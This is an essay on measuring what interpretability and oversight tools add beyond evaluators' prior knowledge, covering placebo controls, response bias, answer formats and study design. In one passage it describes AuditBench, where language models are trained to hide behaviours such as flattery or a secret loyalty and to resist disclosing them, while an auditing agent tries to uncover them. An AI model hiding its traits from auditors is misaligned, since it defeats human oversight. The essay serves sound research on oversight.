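# Measuring what an interpretability tool adds beyond what its evaluators already know

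## What evaluators bring to the test and what the tool adds

Interpretability tools show people how an AI model arrives at its outputs. Some mark the words or pixels that weighed most in a decision. Others produce pictures of what one part of a neural network responds to, or plain sentences in which a language model explains its own answer. Oversight tools help a person supervise an AI system, for instance by gathering evidence for or against a statement the system made, or by pointing out flaws in its work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "amplified oversight" for the larger aim of using AI to strengthen people's ability to supervise AI systems, including systems that may one day outperform humans. Other researchers call this scalable oversight. Here, "tool" refers to any of these aids.

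An interpretability tool can look convincing even when its users learn nothing from it, so researchers test it by asking people questions about an AI system, letting them consult the tool, and counting the right answers. But people can answer many of these questions from common sense, so a high score may reflect what they already knew more than what they learned from the tool.

An evaluator is whoever answers the test's questions. In practice, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the overseer is typically a domain expert or someone trained to detect AI failures. Experiments often use undergraduates or online crowd workers instead, and lately language models in place of people, because human studies are expensive and hard to scale. Many researchers skip the test altogether. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh,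 Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 explainability papers and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a human study.

### The tasks

The most common task is to predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and how well evaluators do this is usually called simulatability. In forward simulation, the evaluator sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the evaluator sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model will do when the input is altered. Hase and Bansal ran both tests with 32 undergraduates, using one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples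 of the model's predictions before predicting its output for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations attached and predicted again.

Other experiments focus on a single unit, a component of an image-recognition network that responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more strongly. Most groups also saw nine reference images, while a control group saw none. For one group, the reference images were feature visualizations, synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

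In auditing experiments, the evaluator looks for a planted flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them to resist disclosing it. The evaluator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model under test and use one extra tool before submitting ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

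The remaining task is to judge whether an AI's answer is right. Jain and colleagues had online participants rate the accuracy of individual sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Some participants worked alone, while others saw parts of an AI assistant's research, which could include search results, quoted evidence, reasoning and a verdict. The scores below come from the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

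| Study | Chance level | Score without the tool | Gain from the most helpful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, census records | 50% | 70.7% | 11.3 points |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 50% | 60% | 7 points |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | none defined | 35.5% | 22.5 points |
| Jain and colleagues | 50% | 69.3% | 4.0 points |

In every study with a chance level, evaluators without the tool beat chance by more than the tool then added to their score. The last column also makes the tools look better than they were overall, because it shows only the best one in each study. On the census records, the four other kinds of explanation that Hase and Bansal tried had no clear effect. In the auditing experiment, one technique for pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

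"Without the tool" also means something different in each row. Hase and Bansal's students had studied examples of the model's predictions, while the auditing agent could question the suspect model until its budget ran out. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. With ten guesses, the agent could also sometimes name a common flaw without evidence. The 35.5% does not separate such guesses from what the agent learned by chatting.

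### Four things in one score

In an invented example, a bank has a model that approves or rejects loan applications, and evaluators read applications and predict the model's decisions. Evaluators with explanations are right 80% of the time, and a comparable group without them is right 76% of the time. Guessing at random between the two decisions would be right 50% of the time.

The evaluators' 80% score is 30 points above chance. But they get 26 of those points without any explanation, from their prior knowledge that a steady income helps an application and heavy debt hurts it. The remaining four points are a first estimate of the tool contribution, the part of the performance that the information in the tool causes.

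Evaluators make fewer lucky guesses as they know more cases, so chance does not contribute the fixed amount that the subtraction suggests. Suppose that evaluators either know the model's decision or toss a coin. A score of 76% then means that they know 52 cases in 100 and guess right on half of the other 48. At 80%, they know 60 and guess right on 20 of the other 40. Under this assumption, the explanations taught them eight more cases, four of which they would have guessed correctly anyway. Real evaluators also have hunches of varying strength, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a gain of four points need not mean that four cases became clear.

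The last factor is response bias, a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the evidence. Suppose the model approved 75 of 100 test applications. Without explanations, evaluators correctly predict 58 of the 75 approvals and 18 of the 25 rejections, for a score of 76. They then receive explanations that contain nothing specific about the model but sound reassuring, so they answer "approve" more readily. They now correctly predict 66 approvals and 14 rejections, for a score of 80. The score rises by the same four points, but the evaluators are no better at telling approvals from rejections (d-prime, the standard measure of that ability, is about 1.33 both times).

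Such leanings appear in real data. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the assistant's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning, the raters did better where the assistant was right and worse where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for people who accept or reject advice from an AI, separating the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general readiness to take advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the underlying theory, signal detection, to people who monitor AI systems for faults.

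### Why prior knowledge goes so far

Developers train models to give correct answers, so an evaluator who knows the correct answer can predict most of what a good model will say without knowing anything about how the model works.

With two possible answers the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, and *k* the share in which the evaluator knows or guesses the right answer. The evaluator simply predicts that the model will give the answer that he or she thinks is right. This prediction succeeds when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, the expected score is

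*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *k*).

For the loan model, the right answer is whether the applicant would repay. If the model gets this right 90% of the time and evaluators get it right 82.5% of the time, the formula gives 0.7425 + 0.0175 = 76%, the same score as the invented no-tool group. An evaluator who always knew the right answer would score 90% without the tool, which is the model's accuracy. As models improve, that evaluator's no-tool score rises equally, which leaves less room for a tool to raise it.

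Independence is a conservative assumption, because people and models tend to get the same cases wrong. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a substantial overlap when the evaluators were language models. They gave the evaluators a description of the task and the names of the possible labels, but no examples of the target model's behaviour and no explanation. On several datasets, the evaluators still predicted more than 70% of the model's outputs. The target model had got half the test items wrong, so an evaluator who always predicted the right answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the evaluators had to predict at least 40% of the model's errors from prior knowledge alone.

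Prior knowledge can also be mistaken for insight into a model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines tools that turn a language model's internal activity into words. Earlier researchers had tested such tools by asking for facts related to the text the model was processing, such as the currency of a country mentioned in it. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a language model that saw only the text. With Llama 3.1, it answered 64% correctly, the same as the better of the two tools. With a second model, Ministral, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for the tool. The tools may still convey information from inside the model, but questions of this kind cannot show that they do.

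Oversight experiments have the same problem. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined those data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that part of the success comes from a simple strategy, in which people answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the chatbot's. A team can outperform both the person and the chatbot this way without anyone catching the chatbot in an error. When Recchia and colleagues chose specialist questions on which unaided participants did little better than chance (55% right, against 50%), participants got 71% right with a language model's help, while the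 model alone got 75%.

Tools can still help evaluators. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanations that 18 recent language models gave for their own answers, on tasks that include predicting people's income and the outcome of a bank's marketing campaign. Five other language models served as evaluators. They saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A four-point gain from the loan explanations would be at the low end of that range, and a gain of this size is easy to miss when other factors also affect the score.

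### True, understandable, useful

Studies of explanations can measure different things. Suppose the loan explanation reads "rejected because of high debt". A researcher may want to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the model would have decided differently if the debt had been lower. Another may want to know whether people understand the explanation well enough to predict what the model will do with the next indebted applicant. A bank would mostly care whether the explanation helps its loan officers make better decisions, for instance by catching more of the model's mistaken rejections.

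An explanation that meets one criterion may not meet the others. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a model's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation that nobody could use, while a simplification may be easy to understand but wrong. In their experiments with 1,150 participants, the standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which explanations helped people anticipate an image classifier's decisions.

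People need to be tested on their understanding, not just asked about it, because their confidence can rise with little gain in accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Better predictions may not lead to better decisions, either. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, criticise researchers for evaluating only faithfulness or prediction when the purpose of an explanation is to improve some decision. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

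The discussion below is about how well evaluators understand and use explanations. Their scores cannot show whether an explanation is true of the model, which takes other methods, chiefly experiments on the model itself. Evaluators may score higher with a false explanation that happens to point to the right answer, and may not improve with a true one that they can't follow.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts interpretability tests by how close they come to real use. In the most realistic tests, experts do their real work with the tool, as when doctors diagnose patients. Next come simplified tasks for lay people, including simulation, the kind of test in the loan example. The least realistic tests involve no participants, and the researcher measures a stand-in for clarity, such as how few variables a model uses. Doshi-Velez and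 Kim thought such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them. Sorting tests by realism doesn't show how much of a score the evaluators would have earned without the tool, and a doctor brings far more prior knowledge to a diagnosis than a crowd worker brings to a puzzle about network units.

Measuring what the tool adds takes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit what the later ones can achieve. The researcher first chooses the comparison conditions, which are a group without the tool and ideally another with a placebo explanation, which looks like the tool's output but carries no information about the AI system. The researcher then chooses the test items and the answer format, which set the chance level and determine how well evaluators can do using common sense alone. Once these are settled, the researcher can choose a scoring method that separates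 discrimination from bias towards one answer, and estimate the tool's contribution from the scores with and without it. Finally, an ideal observer, a calculated evaluator that makes the best possible use of a stated set of information, provides a benchmark for how large that contribution could have been.

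## Choosing the comparison conditions

In the loan example, reassuring explanations raised scores from 76% to 80% although they contained nothing specific about the model. Comparing only groups with and without explanations would have made this look like a success. A third group with placebo explanations would have revealed the mistake, because its score would have risen just as much. A fourth group could have received something the bank already has, such as a list of past applications with the model's decisions. If that group had scored 82%, the bank would have had little reason to pay for explanations.

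Let *N*, *P* and *T* be the average scores without the tool, with the placebo and with the tool. The effect of handing out the tool splits into two parts:

*T* − *N* = (*P* − *N*) + (*T* − *P*).

The first part, *P* − *N*, is the effect of having something to look at. People with an explanation in front of them may try harder, take longer or lean towards one answer. The second part, *T* − *P*, is the effect of the information and comes closest to the tool contribution. If *A* is the score with the simpler alternative, *T* − *A* is how much the tool adds for people who could have used that alternative instead.

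| Group left out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| No tool | How much evaluators would have got right anyway, and whether the placebo itself helped or harmed them |
| Placebo | Whether a gain came from the information or from extra effort, extra time or a new leaning |
| Cheap alternative | Whether evaluators would have done as well with material they already had |

### Making a placebo

The split only works if the placebo affects people's effort and attitude as much as the real tool does, and if it doesn't mislead them, and both requirements are hard to meet.

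The simplest placebo is random output. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, had 796 crowd workers compare pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. The workers looked at one listing at a time and saw each model's prediction, its error, and a bar chart of the features that supposedly mattered most to that model. They then picked the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. In the placebo group, the charts showed random features with random weights.

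On one version of the data, the placebo group scored 60.2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these workers picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned them that this could be wrong. That choice was correct in six of the ten examples. On the other version, it was correct in five of ten, and the placebo group scored 49.5%.

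This changes how to interpret the other scores. On the first version, workers who saw explanations from SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction, scored 69.5%, which is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 above the placebo. Workers who saw the weights of a ridge regression, a simple linear model, scored 46.7%. They seem to have learned nothing when compared with chance, but they also scored 13.5 points below the placebo group, perhaps because the charts distracted them from a more useful cue.

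Even SHAP's 9.3 points are doubtful, because the groups did not all judge the same models. The SHAP group judged models with accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge group judged models with scores of 0.61 and 0.46. The wider gap may have made the SHAP group's question easier. Dinu and colleagues also wanted to challenge the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but every worker saw an explanation, so the study could not test it.

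Colin and colleagues included both a no-explanation group and a placebo group. Participants studied images along with a model's classifications, then predicted how the model would classify new images. Each person completed three rounds of training on five images and testing on seven. The placebo was a map of the regions that catch the eye in a picture, computed without using the model. The researchers hid all explanations during the tests so that participants couldn't get the answers from them.

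Colin and colleagues give each method a Utility score, which is the accuracy of people who trained with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them, combined over the three tests. A Utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

| Task | No explanation | Placebo | Best method | Utility of placebo | Utility of best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 0.95 | 1.34 |
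| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Two kinds of fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The percentages are averages over the three tests. Giving people something to look at did not raise scores much on any task, so extra engagement cannot explain the large gain on huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo results that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the differences are small, and on the leaves the placebo group did slightly better than the group with no explanation. The husky placebo may also have been misleading, because that model classified images by their background, snow or grass, and a map of eye-catching regions probably marked the animal. A misleading placebo lowers *P* and makes the tool look more informative than it is.

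Utility scores are hard to compare across tasks because the highest possible score varies. On the leaves task, perfect performance would give a Utility of 1.33, so no method could have matched the 1.34 from the husky task. Normalized gain avoids this problem by dividing the improvement by the largest improvement possible.

A researcher can also use a real explanation from a different case as the placebo. It has the same style, length and vocabulary as the tool's output, which is harder to achieve with random charts or the random heatmaps used in research on detecting deceptive reviews. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with forecasts of a household's electricity use, using language models as evaluators. The evaluators were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 45.8% with a mismatched one and 47.9% with the correct one. By the formula,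 0.8 of the 2.9 points came from the presence of text and 2.1 from its content, although differences this small may be noise. The evaluators were also more confident with either explanation than with none.

### Degrees of correctness

A researcher can make the explanation worse in steps instead of using a single placebo. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) among random bumps of similar size, and a heatmap showed which stretch mattered. People still had to look at the curve, because the location alone did not reveal the class. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways for some groups, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, and each person saw only one level. The heatmaps looked equally convincing at every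 level, so differences in effort or novelty probably did not cause differences in scores.

Average accuracy was 69.0% at 100% correctness, 62.5% at 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, against a chance level of 50%. Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% reduced accuracy by 14.6 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2). The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a small gain to a loss of 14.8 points. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a loss of ten points or more.

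Participants benefited unevenly, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, some predicted very well and others stayed near chance. In the two lowest groups, nobody scored above 75%. So better heatmaps seem to have helped mainly by increasing the number of people who worked out the rule, and less by slightly improving everyone's guesses.

Baer and colleagues point out that every group saw a heatmap, so they cannot tell whether the heatmap whose viewers scored 55% merely failed to help or drew attention away from the right part of the curve. A baseline group that saw only the curves would settle this. A score of 60% in that group would mean the worst heatmaps were harmful, while 52% would mean they were useless.

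### When plain examples do as well

People find many biases in AI systems by looking at what the systems do. Ordinary users noticed, for example, that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* and argue that an explanation method should therefore have to beat a simple display of inputs and outputs.

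One test used pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Participants had no prior knowledge of these invented animals. With photographs, people can draw on what they already know, as Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt explain in *Two4Two* (2021). In one earlier experiment, some participants reasoned from their knowledge of horse-riding equipment. The image model in the Peeky and Stretchy test relied mainly on the legs, but also on the animal's colour and, more weakly, on the shape of the blocks. It largely ignored the background and the animal's posture. Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the model.

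Of the 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers. One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confidently the model had classified each one as a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures gradually changed in ways that would alter the model's decision. A third saw concepts, which are sets of pictures with highlighted regions marking something the network has supposedly learned to recognise. All three groups saw the same number of images.

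The counterfactual group was right 84.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the grid group, at 80.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but it combined gains and losses that partly cancelled out. Everyone in the counterfactual group recognised that the legs mattered, compared with 86% of the grid group, and 82% recognised the role of colour, compared with 59%. But the counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, and more people wrongly concluded that the background mattered. Someone looking for a hidden bias might still prefer counterfactuals.

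The concept group scored 32.2%, far worse than guessing. Fewer than half of its members realised that the model used the legs, which define the two animals. Without the other groups, a reader might have blamed these results on the difficulty of the task.

Sixt and colleagues made sure the grid left room for improvement. In a preliminary study, only 49% of participants had found the colour bias with it. However, they did not include a group that saw nothing of the model's behaviour. Such a group could have guessed that the legs mattered, so we cannot tell from the 80.8% how much people learned from the grid.

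When an explanation is written in prose, the simpler alternative to compare it with may be the numbers it describes. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues asked their evaluators to judge how far off each electricity forecast was. The evaluators were right 35.8% of the time with only the basic data, and 39.2% of the time when they also had a written explanation and the figures behind it. With the figures but no written explanation, they were right 41.7% of the time, so the gain from 35.8% to 39.2% is no evidence that the writing helped.

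### The same people twice, or different people

The researcher can test each person both with and without the tool, or assign different people to each condition. Testing each person twice requires far fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, which accounts for differences in ability. If individual scores have variance σ² and a person's two scores correlate at *r*, the average change across *n* people has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*, while the difference between the averages of two separate groups of *n* people has variance 2σ²/*n*. With *r* = 0.5, testing each person twice achieves the same precision with a quarter of the participants.

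Tools often add only a little, and small differences take many participants to detect. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which they calculated would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. On the same assumptions, detecting a difference of four points would take about 230 people per group.

People tested before and after seeing explanations may do better the second time even if the explanations don't help. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students predicted the model's outputs for the same inputs before and after reviewing the examples with explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement entirely to the explanations. Colin and colleagues object that the explanations always came second, so practice could also have improved the scores.

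Hase and Bansal's results give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The 11.3-point gain on the census records came from LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum. The other four methods brought gains of 0.3 to 5.3 points, or 3.1 on average. If those four taught the students nothing, practice accounted for about three points of LIME's gain and its explanations for about eight. The 95% confidence interval around LIME's original gain was 8.8 points either way, so those eight points could be noise. The correction is crude, since the other explanations may have taught the students something or confused them. Hase and Bansal did rule out the possibility that students with unlucky first scores simply returned to normal, because the largest gains mostly came from groups that had started above average.

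A control group that reviewed the examples a second time without explanations would have measured the practice effect directly. Everyone would take both tests, and the researcher would subtract the control group's improvement from the tool group's. This design keeps most of the statistical advantage of testing each person twice.

Another common remedy is to have half the participants use the tool first. This balances out practice and fatigue, but not carry-over, because people who start with the tool still remember what they learned from it about the model. Their later scores without the tool are therefore too high, which makes the tool's contribution look too small. Colin and colleagues avoided this by assigning each participant to a single condition.

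### Feedback and time

Evaluators can also learn about the model from the test itself. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked crowd workers to guess the model's exact answer to the same question about each of 100 pictures. Some workers saw the model's real answer after each of their first 50 guesses. On the remaining 50, without further feedback, these workers guessed 51.1% of the answers correctly, compared with 21.3% for workers who received no feedback at any point.

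Some of this learning was shallow, since a worker who had only noticed the model's most common answer to a question, such as "no" to "Is it raining?", could have scored 31.4% by repeating it. The rest required some sense of how the model responded to different pictures. Explanations, which were heatmaps or the model's confidence in its top answers, made no significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

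If only the tool group in such a study received feedback, the tool would get credit for a 30-point improvement. If both groups receive it, the comparison is fair, but it measures what the tool adds for people who already have some experience with the model. That suits a tool for staff who have worked with the same system for years. For auditors new to a model, feedback would make the test unrealistic. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also let each worker take part only once, because familiarity with the model would have carried over. This slowed recruitment because they needed 280 people.

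Explanations take time to read, which can work for or against the tool. Hase and Bansal gave every group the same number of examples but let students read at their own pace, so some explanations may have helped partly by making students study longer. In a chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), reading time worked against the tool. One group got useful advice, one got placebo advice and one got none. The group without advice could play faster and with fewer interruptions, which made it hard to compare with the others. The two groups with advice had more similar experiences. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that in chess puzzles, people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebo ones.

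Researchers can fix the time per question or use a placebo that takes equally long to read. But if the tool's users work under time pressure, its slowness is a drawback, so it makes more sense to let the time vary and report it.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional analysts who check online purchases for fraud. The analysts first saw only the details of each transaction, then the details with a risk score from the retailer's AI model, and finally both with an explanation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made several changes.

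Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the second, as in the analysts' normal work. In the second study, analysts could also pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 transactions per condition, up from 200 or 300 in the earlier study, and measured how much of the possible revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. They also added two placebos, one that highlighted random features of the transaction and one that highlighted irrelevant features, such as the seconds in its timestamp.

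| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2024 | Revenue lost in 2024 | Seconds per decision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| With risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With score and real explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| With score and random explanation | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With score and irrelevant explanation | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

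Neither study shows that explanations made the analysts more accurate than the score alone did. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues, and write that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so the two studies differ less on the explanations themselves than that description suggests.

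The clear reversal was in the effect of the risk score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost six in the second. The different share of fraud does not explain this. In the first study, analysts with the score caught less of the fraud and wrongly blocked more honest customers. In the second, they caught about as much fraud as before and blocked fewer honest customers. Chance may have contributed, because with 200 transactions per condition, the margin of error on the 11-point drop is about ten points either way. The analysts also had more experience by the second study. Because so many things changed at once, nobody can say which mattered most.

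The placebo comparison shows, as the first study could not, that the analysts did about as well when the explanation pointed to the seconds in a timestamp as when it came from an established method. Two of the three real methods also slowed them down by 14 to 16 seconds compared with the score alone. But the analysts seem to have seen through the placebos, since they rated their information as worse with them than with no explanation at all, and an unconvincing placebo is a weak control for effort. The placebos also always came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. That could have made the placebos look less distracting than they would have been at the start.

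### Is a no-tool group realistic?

One could object that beating a group with no tool proves little because such a group is artificial. The retailer's analysts see a risk score in their daily work, and anyone with access to an image model can look at its outputs. Amarasinghe and colleagues raise a related complaint about a trial by Lundberg and colleagues (2018), in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The doctors did better with an AI system that gave predictions and explanations than with their own knowledge alone. Since no group saw the predictions without the explanations, the trial could not show that the explanations contributed anything.

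For someone deciding whether to introduce a tool, the right comparison is what people would otherwise use. The anaesthesiologists would have used the prediction alone, and the fraud analysts would use the risk score.

But what people would otherwise use may be harmful, and only a no-tool group can reveal that. In the first fraud study, the analysts scored 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but they scored highest with neither the score nor explanations. A manager who saw only the first comparison would have added explanations, whereas the full results, taken at face value, suggested hiding the score.

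The usual aids also differ between workplaces, so gains over them are hard to compare. The no-tool score of Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent is a fair baseline for auditors who, like the agent, can chat with the suspect model. An auditor who has only a model's written record would need a different one.

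## Choosing test items and the answer format

Even an excellent explanation won't help evaluators on a question they can all answer without it, such as predicting a loan decision that is obvious from the application. On other questions, only a few of the listed answers are sensible, so evaluators do far better than chance before they see any explanation.

### Answer formats

Predicting "approve" or "reject" for one application at a time is a yes-or-no task close to what a loan officer does. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) also defend the yes-or-no format for its resemblance to real conditions in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*. They tested whether people could tell a real guitar amplifier from a digital imitation, and played one recording at a time because listeners outside the laboratory rarely hear both versions of the same piece.

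The drawback is response bias. Evaluators can lean towards "approve", and both the tool and practice can change how far they lean. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) asked novices whether the loudness of a sound fluctuated. The novices were biased towards yes at first, and the bias took about 1,200 trials to disappear. Evaluators of AI tools rarely answer that many questions, so a researcher who uses this format should expect some bias and include enough items that should be approved, and enough that should be rejected, to measure it.

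Evaluators can also rate their confidence, for example from 1 for "surely rejected" to 6 for "surely approved". They may still favor one answer, but the ratings help separate hunches from knowledge. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations for a model that identifies birds, and participants' confidence on a four-step scale averaged 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong. Loan officers don't normally rate their certainty, though, and *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) mentions a concern that asking for ratings may change how people decide.

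Some researchers offer an "I don't know" button instead. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 people photographs of faces, masked except for the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model, and asked whether each face was angry or happy. With 6% of the pixels visible, only 663 of 1,860 responses named an emotion. The button measures confidence, but it makes accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator knows the model's decision in 40 of 100 cases. If she opts out of the rest, all her answers are right, but if she has to guess between two answers, she scores about 70%. A tool that only made people more willing to guess would therefore appear to make them worse at the task. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, partly so that explanations that apply to only a few cases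 would not look better than they are.

In a two-option forced choice, evaluators see two applications, know that the model rejected exactly one, and have to say which. A leaning towards "approve" doesn't affect the result, because every answer approves one applicant and rejects the other. A yes-or-no test doesn't remove this bias, although Düvel and Kopiez point out that researchers sometimes call it "forced choice" because it has two possible answers. True forced choice also needs slightly fewer participants to detect the same effect. However, it is less realistic, because loan officers don't receive applications in pairs with a guarantee that one will be rejected.

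Evaluators may still prefer a position, such as the left. As *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* explains, accuracy then looks too high whenever the right answer is in the favoured position. Placing the right answer equally often on each side, in random order, stops this preference from inflating the average, but subtler habits remain. When Jones and colleagues gave people forced-choice questions about tones, the listeners tended to favour whichever response had been correct on earlier trials. The researchers calculated that at least 13% of the improvement with practice on one such task came from losing habits like this rather than from hearing better. Evaluators who get no feedback can't follow the last correct answer, though they may have other habits.

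Forced choice doesn't stop people from using prior knowledge. Most people could look at one applicant with a steady income and another deep in debt and pick the one more likely to be rejected, without knowing anything about the model. In Zimmermann and colleagues' image experiment, which used this format, the control group still got 60% right.

Adding more answer options makes lucky guesses less likely, but evaluators have more to read and the researcher has more wrong answers to write. Scores also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. Trippas and colleagues asked 125 people to pick the one logically valid argument from a set. Participants chose correctly 64% of the time with two arguments, 43% with three and 38% with four, against chance levels of 50%, 33% and 25%. Comparing scores from tests with different numbers of options requires a conversion based on signal detection theory.

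Evaluators who answer in their own words, like real auditors, have no options to choose from. They can still use prior knowledge, for example by guessing that a suspect model flatters its users. Free answers also have no defined chance level and are harder to grade. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each free answer with a reference answer. On mathematics problems, whose answers a program could check, the model's grades agreed almost perfectly with the program's (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). Multiple-choice results on the same problems agreed poorly (0.26), mostly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it had failed to solve without seeing the options.

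Descriptions of a flaw are vaguer than mathematical answers. If a loan model penalises certain postcodes, for example, graders could disagree about whether "it rejects poor people" is correct. The researcher should decide in advance what counts as a correct answer and hide from the graders which group wrote each one.

### Wrong options that give the answer away

Suppose the bank's model has a planted flaw and evaluators must pick it from eight options, the format that *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses for image models. The researcher first gives the question to people who have no tool, with these invented results:

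| What does the model wrongly penalise? | Share choosing it without the tool |
|---|---|
| Certain postcodes (the true flaw) | 25% |
| Age | 24% |
| Marital status | 23% |
| First name | 22% |
| Applying on a Tuesday | 2% |
| An even reference number | 2% |
| Writing in capital letters | 1% |
| A long street name | 1% |

With eight options, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. But people dismiss the last four options as silly and choose almost evenly among the rest, so the right baseline is 25%. If evaluators with the tool choose the correct answer, the postcode, 40% of the time, they are 27.5 points above chance but only 15 points above what they would have scored without it. A useless tool would leave them at 25%. With 100 evaluators, that is almost four standard deviations above the result expected from random guessing, so the useless tool would pass a significance test against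 chance.

Comparing scores with chance can also make a helpful tool look useless. If the true flaw were the capital letters, a tool that raised the share of right answers from 1% to 12% would have helped many evaluators, but their score would still be slightly below chance.

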